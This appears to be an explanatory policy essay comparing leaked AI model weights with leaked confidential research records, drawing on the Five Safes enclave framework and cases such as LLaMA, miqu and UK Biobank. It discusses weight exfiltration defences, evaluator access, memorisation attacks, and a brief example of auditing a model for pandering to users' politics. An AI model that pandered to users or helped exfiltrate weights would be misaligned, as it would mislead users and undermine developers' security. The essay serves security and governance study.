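# How a leak of AI model weights differs from a leak of confidential research data, and which data-enclave safeguards still work

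## What research data enclaves protect, and what model weights are

A research data enclave is a controlled room or remote server where approved researchers analyse confidential records about people without taking the records away. Statistical offices and health studies run enclaves because the records are valuable to science but a leak could harm the people they describe. Companies that build frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, now face a similar request. Outside evaluators want to examine a model's internals, which are stored in a file that the company does not want to release. An enclave might work here too, depending on how the contents of the model file differ from those of the records and what someone could do with a stolen copy of each.

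### Records about people

The files in an enclave hold microdata, which means data with one record per person, household or firm, as opposed to published totals and averages. Here is an invented extract from a health survey:

| Record | Age | Sex | District | Occupation | Diagnosis | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | F | Northam | Teacher | Asthma | £31,000 |
| 2 | 71 | M | Northam | Retired | Diabetes | £18,000 |
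| 3 | 46 | F | Lower Marl | Vet | Depression | £58,000 |
| 4 | 45 | M | Lower Marl | Farm worker | None | £24,000 |

The survey office has de-identified these data by removing names and addresses, but the woman in record 3 can still be identified. Lower Marl has only one vet, so anyone who has taken a dog to her can read off her diagnosis and income. Statisticians call this re-identification: working out whom a de-identified record describes, usually by matching it with other information. That information can come from a newspaper, a professional register or memory. No single column identifies her, because the country has thousands of vets and many women of 46, but her occupation and town together do. Real files have far more columns, and so far more combinations that fit a single person. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) includes the chance that a researcher recognises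 somebody without trying among the things a statistical office should consider.

The office could also drop occupation or replace the district with a region. Each change would protect the vet further but make the data less useful to the researcher. In *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, Green and Ritchie (2023) describe this trade-off for three versions of one dataset. A version on the open internet needs full anonymisation, because nobody controls who uses it. A version for download under licence can keep more information, but little geographical detail. The enclave version loses only its direct identifiers, because the controls around the file provide the remaining protection.

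### One researcher's path through an enclave

Suppose an economist wants to know whether a diagnosis of depression lowers people's later earnings. She needs records like the ones above for many thousands of people. In the process Bailie and Gong describe, she first applies to the statistical office, naming her project and the data it requires. The office reviews her qualifications, her institution and the purpose of the work, may ask for an ethics board's approval, and decides which data she can see and where. She also completes compulsory training and signs terms of use. These usually include promises not to re-identify anyone and not to share access with unauthorised people, according to *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021), which uses another common name for enclaves.

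She then travels to a physical site, such as one of the US Census Bureau's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, or logs in to a remote server, such as the Australian Bureau of Statistics' DataLab. She runs her analyses there, and the data file stays where it is.

Once the economist has results, she applies again to take them out, and the office checks that they reveal nothing about any individual. This step is called output checking. A regression coefficient estimated from 40,000 people will normally pass, but a table of average income by occupation and district will not, because the cell for vets in Lower Marl contains only one person and the average is that person's salary. The economist merges some districts, resubmits, and publishes.

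Most of these arrangements have a common description in the Five Safes, a framework that judges data access on five dimensions:

- Safe projects: the purpose of the work is lawful, ethical and worth the access.
- Safe people: the users have the skill and the integrity to handle the data properly.
- Safe settings: the physical and technical environment prevents misuse and brings mistakes to light.
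- Safe data: the file holds enough detail for the project and no more.
- Safe outputs: the results that leave give away nothing about an individual.

The Five Safes framework comes from the UK Office for National Statistics. According to Green and Ritchie, its board received a proposal for a virtual research data centre in early 2003, with a framework attached that had four of the five dimensions. The fifth, safe data, had been added by 2008. The name came in the early 2010s, at the suggestion of a researcher from New Zealand. A UK government page, *The Five Safes Framework* (2025), dates all of its development to the 2010s, which seems right only for the name.

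Green and Ritchie insist that the dimensions are scales to be set jointly, and that a weak control in one is acceptable if the others compensate. An enclave holds a very revealing file, so it relies on strict control of projects, people, settings and outputs. If one of those four controls stops working when a different kind of file is put inside, the other three have to make up for it. Green and Ritchie limit their account to research uses such as statistical analysis, and set AI modelling aside as a different challenge.

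### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, when the developer's computers adjust them repeatedly to improve the model's predictions. The weights and the code to run them make up a working model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them to numbers. It passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic, where the weights largely determine the result. The last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference.

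Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original training cost. Developers use it to make a raw model helpful and to train it to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune the model for other purposes.

A weight file contains no records about individuals, and a single weight means nothing to a reader. But a model can retain traces of the data it was trained on. The output checker therefore faces a hard problem when a researcher trains a model on health records inside an enclave and then asks to take the model out.

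The size of such a file usually has to be estimated, because developers of closed models seldom publish the number of weights. OpenAI withheld even the size of GPT-4, as *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) notes. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight, or one terabyte at one byte per weight. That fits on a portable drive. Sending it unnoticed over a narrow connection is harder, so the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) puts weights in isolated "weight enclaves" with a limit on outbound bandwidth. The vet's record, by contrast, fits in one sentence, and a visitor could memorize it.

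### Why evaluators want more than questions and answers

Evaluators distinguish three levels of access, defined here as in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, they send inputs to the model and observe its outputs. With grey-box access, they also see a limited part of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens or some of its activations (the intermediate values it computes). With white-box access, they have full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result), and can fine-tune it. According to the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations have only black-box access.

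Questioning a model can turn up an input that triggers a fault, but it cannot show that no such input exists. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can hold many conversations, some as a conservative and some as a liberal, and look for differences, but finding none is weak evidence that the model doesn't pander. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal state which kind of user it is talking to. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no representation of the user's politics to pander to, which is much stronger evidence. Fine-tuning also helps the auditor by bringing out abilities that the developer's safety training suppressed but did not remove.

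To measure how far access limits research, Bucknall and Trager collected 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. In 32 of the papers, the researchers or their organisation had built the model under study, 22 used openly available models, and only 6 relied entirely on a developer's API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's inner workings, relied on an API alone. Seven interviewees, all academics, said access was a major factor in which projects they took on. The study also has the best evidence against the need for deeper access. Basic question-and-answer access was enough for much evaluation work at the time, and the researchers disagreed about whether interpretability would ever become a dependable test of safety.

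Regulators have begun to rely on outside evaluations, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for evaluators without defining it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to fill the gap, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. Its main argument concerns false negatives, in which an evaluator misses a dangerous ability that the model has. It also reports that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on closed models. The evidence that white-box access helps find hidden behaviour comes from open models, so applying it to closed frontier models is an extrapolation. The extrapolation is fair because the techniques depend on having the model's internals,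 not on who owns them.

"White-box" access can mean either that an evaluator can run anything on the weights or that the evaluator has a copy of them, and the difference matters a good deal for enclaves. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for the first case, in which an auditor runs arbitrary processes on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters. In their tally, that auditor can perform every technical test of the model that one with unrestricted access can. If that is right, evaluators, like the economist, do not need the file to leave the building.

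### Where the proposals for secure rooms come from

People who propose secure rooms for examining model weights mostly cite precedents other than data enclaves. Casper and colleagues suggest hosting auditors at the developer's premises in a "secure research environment", and cite as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. For the legal side, they cite financial auditing. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) also favors on-site evaluation and cites the IAEA, but acknowledges that AI has no equivalent body. Charnock and colleagues list document rooms, escorts and personnel screening, and cite financial and medicines regulators for these measures.

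*Beyond the Binary* (2026) comes closest to explicitly borrowing the enclave model for weights. It uses two biomedical repositories as models for access to powerful AI: dbGaP and UK Biobank, a British health study that has itself had a leak. But it proposes letting credentialed researchers download the weights, which in Green and Ritchie's scheme is closer to the licensed file than to the enclave. It separately suggests sandboxes, where researchers have no direct access to the raw weights. Two other proposals mention data enclaves by name and apply them to data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) would keep hazardous biological training data in trusted research environments and bar the export of raw weights trained on the most hazardous of it. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) proposes an enclave for social-media records, modelled on the Census Bureau's centres.

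Even so, the two fields have developed some of the same safeguards. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board that would weigh each outside project's benefits against its risks, which is effectively project approval. Casper and colleagues describe a scheme in which auditors develop tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. The Census Bureau has similarly given researchers synthetic survey data to develop their programs on, then run the finished programs on the confidential file. The analogy with enclaves is therefore worth testing, but it has to be judged on its merits, since few of the people designing access to weights have argued for it.

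The term "hardware enclave" can be confused with "data enclave", but it means a processor feature that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and can prove which code is running. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports a trial of one by the UK AI Safety Institute, the developer Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined. The weights stayed hidden from the evaluator throughout, so the evaluator did not have white-box access.

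### Leaked copies and unauthorised use

Two things can go wrong in any of these arrangements. A leaked copy is a copy of the records or weights held by someone not entitled to it. Unauthorised use is when someone not entitled to a model or dataset uses it through its owner's system without taking a copy. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists these risks separately, with model theft as one category and stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose as others.

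Being able to query a model is very different from having its weights. Someone with an evaluator's stolen password can query the model until the company notices and cancels the password, but someone with the weights can run the model on other machines, where the company can't cut off access. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities, is a partial exception because it lets someone without the weights obtain part of their value. Bucknall and Trager warned about this in 2023.

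With confidential records, seeing the data can be almost as good as having a copy. If an economist looks up a vet's record out of curiosity and learns that the vet has depression, no copy has left the enclave and the office can end her access that afternoon, but she still knows about the depression. Many of the enclave's safeguards exist to prevent this, including the promise not to re-identify anyone and the check for table cells with only one person in them. A weight file has no personal records to look up in this way, so some of the enclave's safeguards were designed around properties that weights lack.

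## The conceptual argument: information about people versus a working tool

The case against copying data enclaves for weights starts from what a thief can do with each file. A record contains facts about somebody, and the thief gains by knowing them. A weight file, together with the code to run it, performs tasks, and the thief gains by setting it to work. Five more specific claims seem to follow:

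1. A leaked record mainly hurts the person it describes, while leaked weights can hurt people with no link to the file.
2. Harm from records grows with the number of people covered and the detail about each, while harm from weights grows with how often someone runs the model, and for what.
3. Weights give their holder an ability straight away.
4. One record can do harm alone, while a small piece of a weight file is of little use.
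5. Records need matching information or a motive before they do harm, while weights need computers and software.

Some of these hold up much better than others.

### Who is hurt

If the survey file with the vet from Lower Marl leaks, she may lose clients, or an insurer may charge her more. The harm can spread to people close to her, as when a genetic record reveals something about its owner's sister, but they still have a connection to someone in the file. A stolen model can harm people with no connection to anyone involved in training it. For example, a criminal could use it to break into a hospital's network and put patients at risk. Whoever holds the model could also remove its safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and wouldn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that give developers a reason to be careful.

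Records can also harm people who are not in them. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board, gives the example of a bank with an anonymised file of old loans. Borrowers with a certain combination of attributes have tended to default. A new applicant who was never in the file has the same combination, so the bank rates her as high risk and may refuse her a loan. The regulators still accept that the file could be anonymous, because the bank relied on a general pattern and had no data about her.

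The EDPB suggests telling such cases apart by producing the released data twice, once with a person's records and once without. An inference that works only with the first version relies on that person's data. If the survey office deletes record 3, the vet's diagnosis disappears from the leaked file, but the loan applicant has no record to delete.

The regulators wrote this test for inferences about people, but it also gives a clear result when applied to misuse of a model. A model that could help someone break into the hospital could still do so if any one person's data were removed from its training set. The patients are in the same position as the loan applicant, except that the harm to them may be far worse and no data-protection rule was meant to prevent it.

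So the first claim is right about the harms that enclaves guard against. Enclaves don't prevent harm from general patterns, because they exist to let researchers publish those patterns. Bailie and Gong describe the Five Safes as a theory of disclosure risk, and they mention large language models as a case where it is hard even to say whom the information is about. It is harder still to identify the future victims of a stolen model, so a developer whose weights leak has no particular people to notify, whereas a statistical office can notify everyone in a leaked microdata file.

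### How much harm is possible

The harm from leaked records has a rough ceiling, which is the sum of the worst that disclosure could do to each person in the file. A second thief may add to the damage, because an insurer and a blackmailer would use the vet's diagnosis differently, but the hundredth adds little. With leaked weights, the harm adds up over every use of the model, and nothing in the file limits the number of uses, so a copy that can write one fraudulent email can write a million.

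Adding up the harm to each person in a leaked data file can understate the total. For example, a blackmailer who holds a minister's medical history might extract something that harms a whole country. The harm from leaked weights is limited by what the model can do and how often the holder can afford to run it.

The cost of running a stolen model could seriously limit what a thief can do with it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which the computing power used for training stays at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while the computing power used to run models grows a hundredfold. A thief would then save the cost of training but still have to pay to run the model. At close to the scale on which people use the leading models, running it would cost much more than training it had.

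This case is hypothetical, and how far high running costs limit misuse depends on what the thief wants. A thief who plans to sell access to millions of customers needs data centres, but one who wants help with a single attack on one network may need only a few servers for a few weeks. High running costs therefore reduce the number of misuses but may not prevent the worst one.

### What the holder gets

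The claim about immediate ability comes from a comparison between weights and research ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, examines how AI developers could protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It argues that someone who steals a frontier model's weights gets "immediate, deployable capability" and can run or fine-tune the model without further research. Stealing an insight does not provide a working model, and the thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use it.

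An insight can still be more valuable to a thief than model weights, because it improves every model the thief later builds. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. A rival who learned of it before publication would have had nothing to deploy, but could have made each later model more useful. The study is based on a literature scan and the judgements of 20 experts, and it does not measure what any particular theft would be worth.

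Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not consider microdata either, but several of the properties they use to describe insights also apply to microdata, including size. They point out that small, simple insights are hard to secure because one person can memorise them. Workshop participants thought that even the idea behind the transformer, the design most language models are based on, could have leaked through a conversation at a party. A single microdata record is even smaller. Weights are very large, and a developer can keep them on servers and off laptops entirely, which RAND's earlier work on weights required at its second-lowest security level.

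In the RAND study, transferability is how easily an insight carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Weights are less transferable than a good training method because they are one particular model, but fine-tuning can adapt that model to many purposes. An insurer, a rival practice or a blackmailer could use the vet's record, but only in dealing with the vet.

Shelf life is how long something stays valuable. An insight loses its value when a better technique replaces it or someone else discovers it, and weights lose theirs when better models become available. A diagnosis doesn't become obsolete in these ways. The vet's income will be out of date in a few years, but her medical history may matter for as long as she lives.

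RAND also asks whether outsiders can infer an insight from what a company makes public. Microdata have the same weakness. In an example from the EDPB, a firm reveals that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. Internal reports show that there are six engineers and that the five in one team together earn €480,000. Anyone with both sets of figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Output checkers have to watch for this kind of subtraction, and distillation raises a similar problem for developers.

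Like insights, microdata leak easily, but they apply more narrowly than either insights or weights. RAND's contrast between weights and insights does not carry over to records, because anyone can use the vet's record just by reading it, without a research programme. If anything, the record is more immediately useful than a weight file, which the holder cannot use without a machine large enough to run it. The two differ in that the record gives its holder knowledge about one woman, while the weights give an ability to perform many tasks.

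### Whether a fragment is enough

A thief who is cut off after copying only the vet's row of the survey file harms the vet as much as one who copies the whole file. The EDPB applies the same reasoning when it treats a dataset as anonymous only if the chance of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it.

A small part of a weight file seems obviously worth much less, since each layer of a model works on the output of the one before. The best evidence for this is indirect. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to let strangers train a model together without any of them being able to take a working copy. Each participant holds only a few layers, but could collect them all by repeatedly leaving and rejoining. The system therefore keeps changing the layers so that those collected at different times don't work together.

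It does this by choosing a random invertible matrix T, multiplying one layer's outgoing weights by T, and multiplying the next layer's incoming weights by the inverse, T⁻¹. Since XTT⁻¹ = X for any signal X between the layers, the whole model behaves as before. But a layer from before the change won't work with an adjacent layer from after it.

The researchers then simulated a theft using Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with about a billion weights. They assembled it from mismatched layers and measured its perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. The score was above 60,000, about the same as for a model with random weights. Further training could repair the damage, but lowering the perplexity to 20 took roughly 60% of the computation needed to reach 20 from scratch.

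This supports the claim that weights are valuable mainly as a set, with two reservations. First, the thief in this experiment had every layer in scrambled form, whereas a real thief whose download was interrupted would have some layers intact and others missing. Second, a 40% saving could still make a scrambled copy worth stealing, because frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, though nobody has shown that the proportion holds at that scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that access to weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model, and part of a file might be enough for that.

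Even with these reservations, divisibility makes weights easier to guard than records. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists two main advantages for the defender: weights are large, and a model's operations and outputs are predictable, consisting largely of matrix multiplications and text. The attacker's main advantage is that users expect to query the model an enormous number of times a day, so a thief can hide in legitimate traffic. Slowing a theft helps a developer who detects it before most of the file is gone, but it does little to help a statistical office protect a single row.

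### What else the holder needs

A stranger who reads record 3 sees a 46-year-old vet with depression, but one of her neighbours would recognise her. The EDPB's legal test accounts for this difference, so the same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another, depending on what else each could find out and at what cost. Its list of people who might identify someone includes partners, colleagues and neighbours as well as criminals and foreign intelligence agencies. The test also counts help that a holder could buy, since a company that lacks the skill to re-identify people can hire someone who has it.

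To use stolen model weights, a thief needs powerful computers, suitable software and some expertise, and can rent or hire most of these. Identifying people in leaked research data also takes something extra, such as local knowledge about a town's vet, so the difference is one of degree. It still affects how governments can respond to a leak, because they can restrict sales of advanced chips but not what people know about their neighbours.

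The claim is weakest on motive. The EDPB cautions against assuming that a leaked record is harmless because its holder has no reason to look anybody up. Motives are hard to establish and can change, and people sometimes identify others by accident. It is much harder to imagine someone using a stolen frontier model to attack a hospital by accident. Harm from leaked weights therefore probably depends more on motive than harm from leaked records does, although a careless holder could still pass the weights on to someone who wants to misuse them.

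### Models that memorise personal data

An obvious objection to the whole argument is that weights are information too, and can retain traces of records about people.

*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) places trained models anywhere between a summary statistic and a copy of the original records, depending on how much they retain. A linear regression is at the summary end, because its few coefficients come from summary statistics of the training data. Large models are at the other end, because their billions of weights have room for details of individual records. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points to a large literature on two ways of getting those details out. In an extraction attack, the attacker induces the model to reproduce training data. In membership inference, the attacker guesses from the model's response to a record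 whether that record was in the training set. A correct guess can itself disclose a diagnosis, for example if all the training data came from patients of a depression clinic.

Data enclaves already treat trained models as risky outputs. Reel, Cole and Jefferson, who worked on the UK project GRAIMATTER, explain that ordinary output checking fails for models because even a simple one is usually too big for a person to read, and nobody can tell by looking at it whether it reveals confidential data. Outsiders can also attack a model after its release. The project recommended that enclave staff attack each model themselves first, and accepted that some models might never be safe to release. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) reports that researchers in UK enclaves can train models but cannot export them, which prevents others from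 reproducing their results.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls access to large collections of human genetic data. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model trained on this data, including its weights, as a derivative of the data. Researchers may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and may not keep it when the project closes. NIH said it set these rules because such models may memorise and leak their training data.

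A test for memorisation can miss a real leak that affects only a few people. Brännvall and colleagues imagine a membership test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. With 1,000 training records, the tester should expect one flag even if the model has memorised nothing, so two or three more would not stand out. The people affected are often outliers, so the only vet in Lower Marl is at greater risk than a retired man in Northam.

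The objection therefore refutes the claim that weights contain no personal information, but it does not make the risk from a stolen tool a privacy risk. Differential privacy, the standard remedy for memorisation, limits how much one person's data can change a model, usually by adding random noise. Brännvall and colleagues value it because the guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, which suits a leaked file that nobody can retrieve. But the method is meant to preserve what the model learns from the population as a whole. A model trained this way could reveal almost nothing about any individual and still be very good at finding flaws in hospital software, and an output checker who looked only for personal data would approve it.

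### Data that confer an ability

Another objection is that some datasets describe no person and are dangerous because of what they make possible. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* makes this case for data about viruses, using two biological models.

The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and the model did noticeably worse on virus-related tasks. The developers of Evo 2, which models genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Evo 2 then did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. After other researchers fine-tuned it on human virus sequences, it became better at predicting sequences outside its training data, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

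On this basis the proposal sorts biological data into five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of data and carries no restrictions. The highest covers, for example, laboratory measurements of virus variants that spread more easily or cause worse disease than natural ones. Data in the top two levels would go into research enclaves. The proposal assumes that a dataset mainly gives models abilities related to its contents, but acknowledges that this may be wrong, because several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will do. The experiments also measured prediction, which falls short of designing a more dangerous virus.

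Still, the example shows that the important distinction is between information about people and the means of doing something, rather than between data and weights, and that some data fall into the second category. Pathogen data are closer to one of RAND's insights than to a finished model, because their holder still has to train something with them. But as with weights, the people a leak could harm do not appear in the file. Staff at the proposed enclaves would therefore screen outputs for dangerous sequences and laboratory instructions as well as personal data.

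### Differences of kind and of degree

The table sorts the properties by whether the difference would remain if the records were more numerous or the model smaller.

| Property | Microdata about people | Frontier model weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be hurt | The people described, and those close to them | Anyone the holder uses the model against | Kind |
| What the harm grows with | Number of people and sensitivity of the facts | Number and purpose of uses, within the model's abilities | Kind |
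| What the holder gets | Facts, usable on reading | An ability, usable once the model is running | Kind |
| Transferability | Useful only for dealing with the people described | Useful for many tasks, and more after fine-tuning | Kind |
| Size | As little as one sentence | Often a terabyte or more | Degree |
| Smallest harmful part | One record | Probably most of the file | Degree |
| What else the holder needs | Matching information, which may be in someone's memory | Powerful computers, software and a purpose | Degree |
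| Shelf life | Up to a lifetime for some facts | Until better models are easy to get | Degree |
| Personal data inside | Throughout | Some, where the model has memorised it | Degree |
| Recall of a leaked copy | Not possible | Not possible | None |

The differences of kind cause the most trouble for safeguards that depend on knowing whom a file describes, such as removing identifiers or checking tables for cells that contain only one person. Most of the differences of degree make weights easier to guard, especially their large size. Some models, such as one trained on health records, can expose the people in their training data and also work as tools, so an enclave that holds one has to protect those people's privacy and prevent the model from being used to harm others.

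## Recorded leaks of personal records and of model weights

Public cases of leaked records and leaked weights test some of these differences. It helps to compare leaks that happened in similar ways, because a careless hospital researcher and a foreign intelligence service have little in common, whether the files are records or weights.

| Case | What got out | How | How it came to light | Harm shown in public |
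|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Someone posted files meant for approved researchers | The files were public | None traced to the leak |
| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed weights | A customer's employee leaked them | The files were public | None traced to the leak |
| UK Biobank, 2022–2026 | Health records, in many separate files | Approved researchers published them by mistake | Searches of code-sharing sites | One volunteer identified, with her help |
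| UK Biobank, April 2026 | Health records | Outsiders used researchers' accounts | Anonymous tip | Distress, withdrawals and a halt to research |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the model, with no known copy | Outsiders used a contractor's access | Outside tip | None known |
| US Office of Personnel Management, 2015 | Background checks on 21.5 million people | Hackers used a contractor's password | The agency's own staff, after 11 months | Spies recalled from Beijing |

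### Copies in the hands of approved recipients

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. Researchers at universities, public bodies and company laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. Those it approved downloaded the files under a non-commercial licence. This corresponds to download under licence in Green and Ritchie's scheme for microdata, and only the licence restrained recipients from passing the files on. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion weights, or 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is small enough for people to share from home.

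Anyone could confirm that the leak was genuine by downloading the model and running it. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it kept the process going and never publicly named a culprit. Within another week, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop.

Harm is much harder to find. In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta to warn of fraud, malware and harassment. As evidence, they cited text that LLaMA would write on request, such as a message from a supposed son begging for money. They did not point to anyone who had received such a message and paid.

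A model from the French developer Mistral leaked in a similar way in January 2024, when an anonymous account posted it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, under the name "miqu". The model had 70 billion weights, and users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model Mistral offered only as a paid service. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He said it was an old model that Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2 and had distributed quite openly. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that each weight was stored in fewer bits, which reduced the file to less than 50 gigabytes. It still worked well enough for users to guess where it came from. Mensch also said that it carried a watermark, a type of hidden mark that can show which recipient a copy came from.

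No public report ties a crime to miqu either. That is weak reassurance about a leak of a frontier model's weights, because almost anyone could already download Llama 2 for free, and a criminal who used miqu gained only its advantage over Llama 2.

UK Biobank, the British health study with half a million volunteers, used to distribute its records much as Meta distributed LLaMA. From 2012 it let approved researchers download de-identified files and analyse them on their own computers, under a contract that required them to keep the files secure and delete them when the project ended. About 1,500 institutions had this permission, according to UK Biobank's oversight committee (2026). Journals often ask researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers who put theirs on the code-sharing site GitHub also uploaded participants' records.

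UK Biobank first found such a file in 2022 and found more as journals asked more researchers to share code, its chief executive writes in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*. A Guardian investigation made the problem widely known in March 2026. Rocher and Morley report in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that one file held millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for over 400,000 participants. About a quarter of the files named in UK Biobank's removal requests contained genetic data, according to the forum post *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*.

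The newspaper also tested UK Biobank's claim that the records were anonymous. A volunteer gave a reporter her month and year of birth and details of a major operation, which were enough to pick out her hospital diagnoses, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026). Collins argues that this was not a failure of confidentiality, because the volunteer supplied the matching facts herself and there is no evidence that any participant has been identified against their will. Rocher and Morley reply that combinations of ordinary demographic and health details are often unique, even in an incomplete dataset.

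Rocher and Morley have the stronger argument. The match did not depend on the volunteer's consent, which only made the test ethical, and many people know when a friend was born and that she once had a serious operation. UK Biobank withholds rare occupations, so a client who knew the vet from Lower Marl only by her job could not have found her, but a friend who had been to her fortieth birthday party and visited her in hospital probably could have.

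The researchers who used GitHub exposed records by mistake, and different people repeated that mistake, whereas whoever posted LLaMA and miqu did so deliberately. Size probably explains part of this difference. GitHub rejects ordinary uploads of files over 100 megabytes, so a table of diagnoses can be uploaded accidentally along with code, but a 130-gigabyte model can't. A description of a model can also leak by accident much more easily than the model itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, left details about Mythos in a publicly accessible database before announcing the model in April 2026.

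The large size of model weights does not stop a recipient who has a full copy from sharing it. In both the Meta and Mistral leaks, one such person among all those trusted with the weights was enough.

### Borrowed accounts in April 2026

By April 2026 UK Biobank had stopped most downloads. Since mid-2024 it had required new projects to analyse the data on a remote platform that blocked downloads of the original files. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, warned UK Biobank by email that participants' records were for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba.

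The June report by UK Biobank's oversight committee attributes the listings to a gap in the platform's export controls. Researchers could still take out the results of their analyses, and no system checked whether a "result" was really a table of participants. UK Biobank believes that the people responsible modified the records so that the block on the original files no longer applied, then exported them. Early commentary had blamed the old downloads. The PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* attributed both the listings and the GitHub leaks to data that had left controlled environments, and ruled out malicious intent.

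UK Biobank had followed the Five Safes and nominally had a control for every dimension. However, its control on outputs was to review the papers that researchers published, which can catch a revealing table in a journal article but can't stop somebody from downloading a file and selling it.

The study's staff looked through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis or summary statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants. The first advertised data on all 500,000 participants, and its seller sent screenshots to staff who posed as a buyer. The screenshots led staff to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital, whose lead researcher reported that a postgraduate not registered on the project had used a colleague's credentials. Another listing led them to Tongji Hospital, where the lead researcher gave a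 similar account of a temporary employee.

A screenshot in the remaining listing showed identifiers that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. But the dataset that the hospital examined after contacting the seller had been supplied to another project, at a hospital in Shanghai, and nobody has explained the mismatch.

The staff could trace the listings because the codes that replace participants' names had been issued to particular projects. The codes reveal which project the data came from, but not who took the data. A watermark can help trace leaked weights in a similar way.

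UK Biobank says its account relies heavily on what the hospitals and lead researchers told it, and that it had limited opportunity to verify this independently. It does not know the sellers' motives or who stood to benefit. A firm working for the study obtained five datasets connected with the listings. Four contained public summary statistics, and one, from the Tongji case, appeared to contain genuine records. So there is good evidence that some real records were for sale. The evidence that somebody was selling the entire study is weaker, because it consists of the wording of an advertisement and screenshots of a small part of the data.

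UK Biobank also believes that nobody bought the records. The minister Ian Murray told Parliament on 23 April that "the vendor" did not think there had been any purchases (Hallam, 2026, *UK*). But a buyer could have paid a seller privately, because Xianyu carries only the advertisement and sellers deliver the data by other means, such as a cloud drive. At least one seller did hand over genuine records, though to UK Biobank's own investigator.

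UK Biobank knows of no participant who was identified from these records. By 22 May it had received 1,716 calls and emails about the incident, and 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants it could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. Earlier press reports about access by Chinese researchers had led to 166 withdrawals. The disruption to research was more visible. UK Biobank closed its platform on 23 April, emailed more than 28,000 researchers, and stopped analyses that were in progress. Some users worried about thesis deadlines and funded projects.

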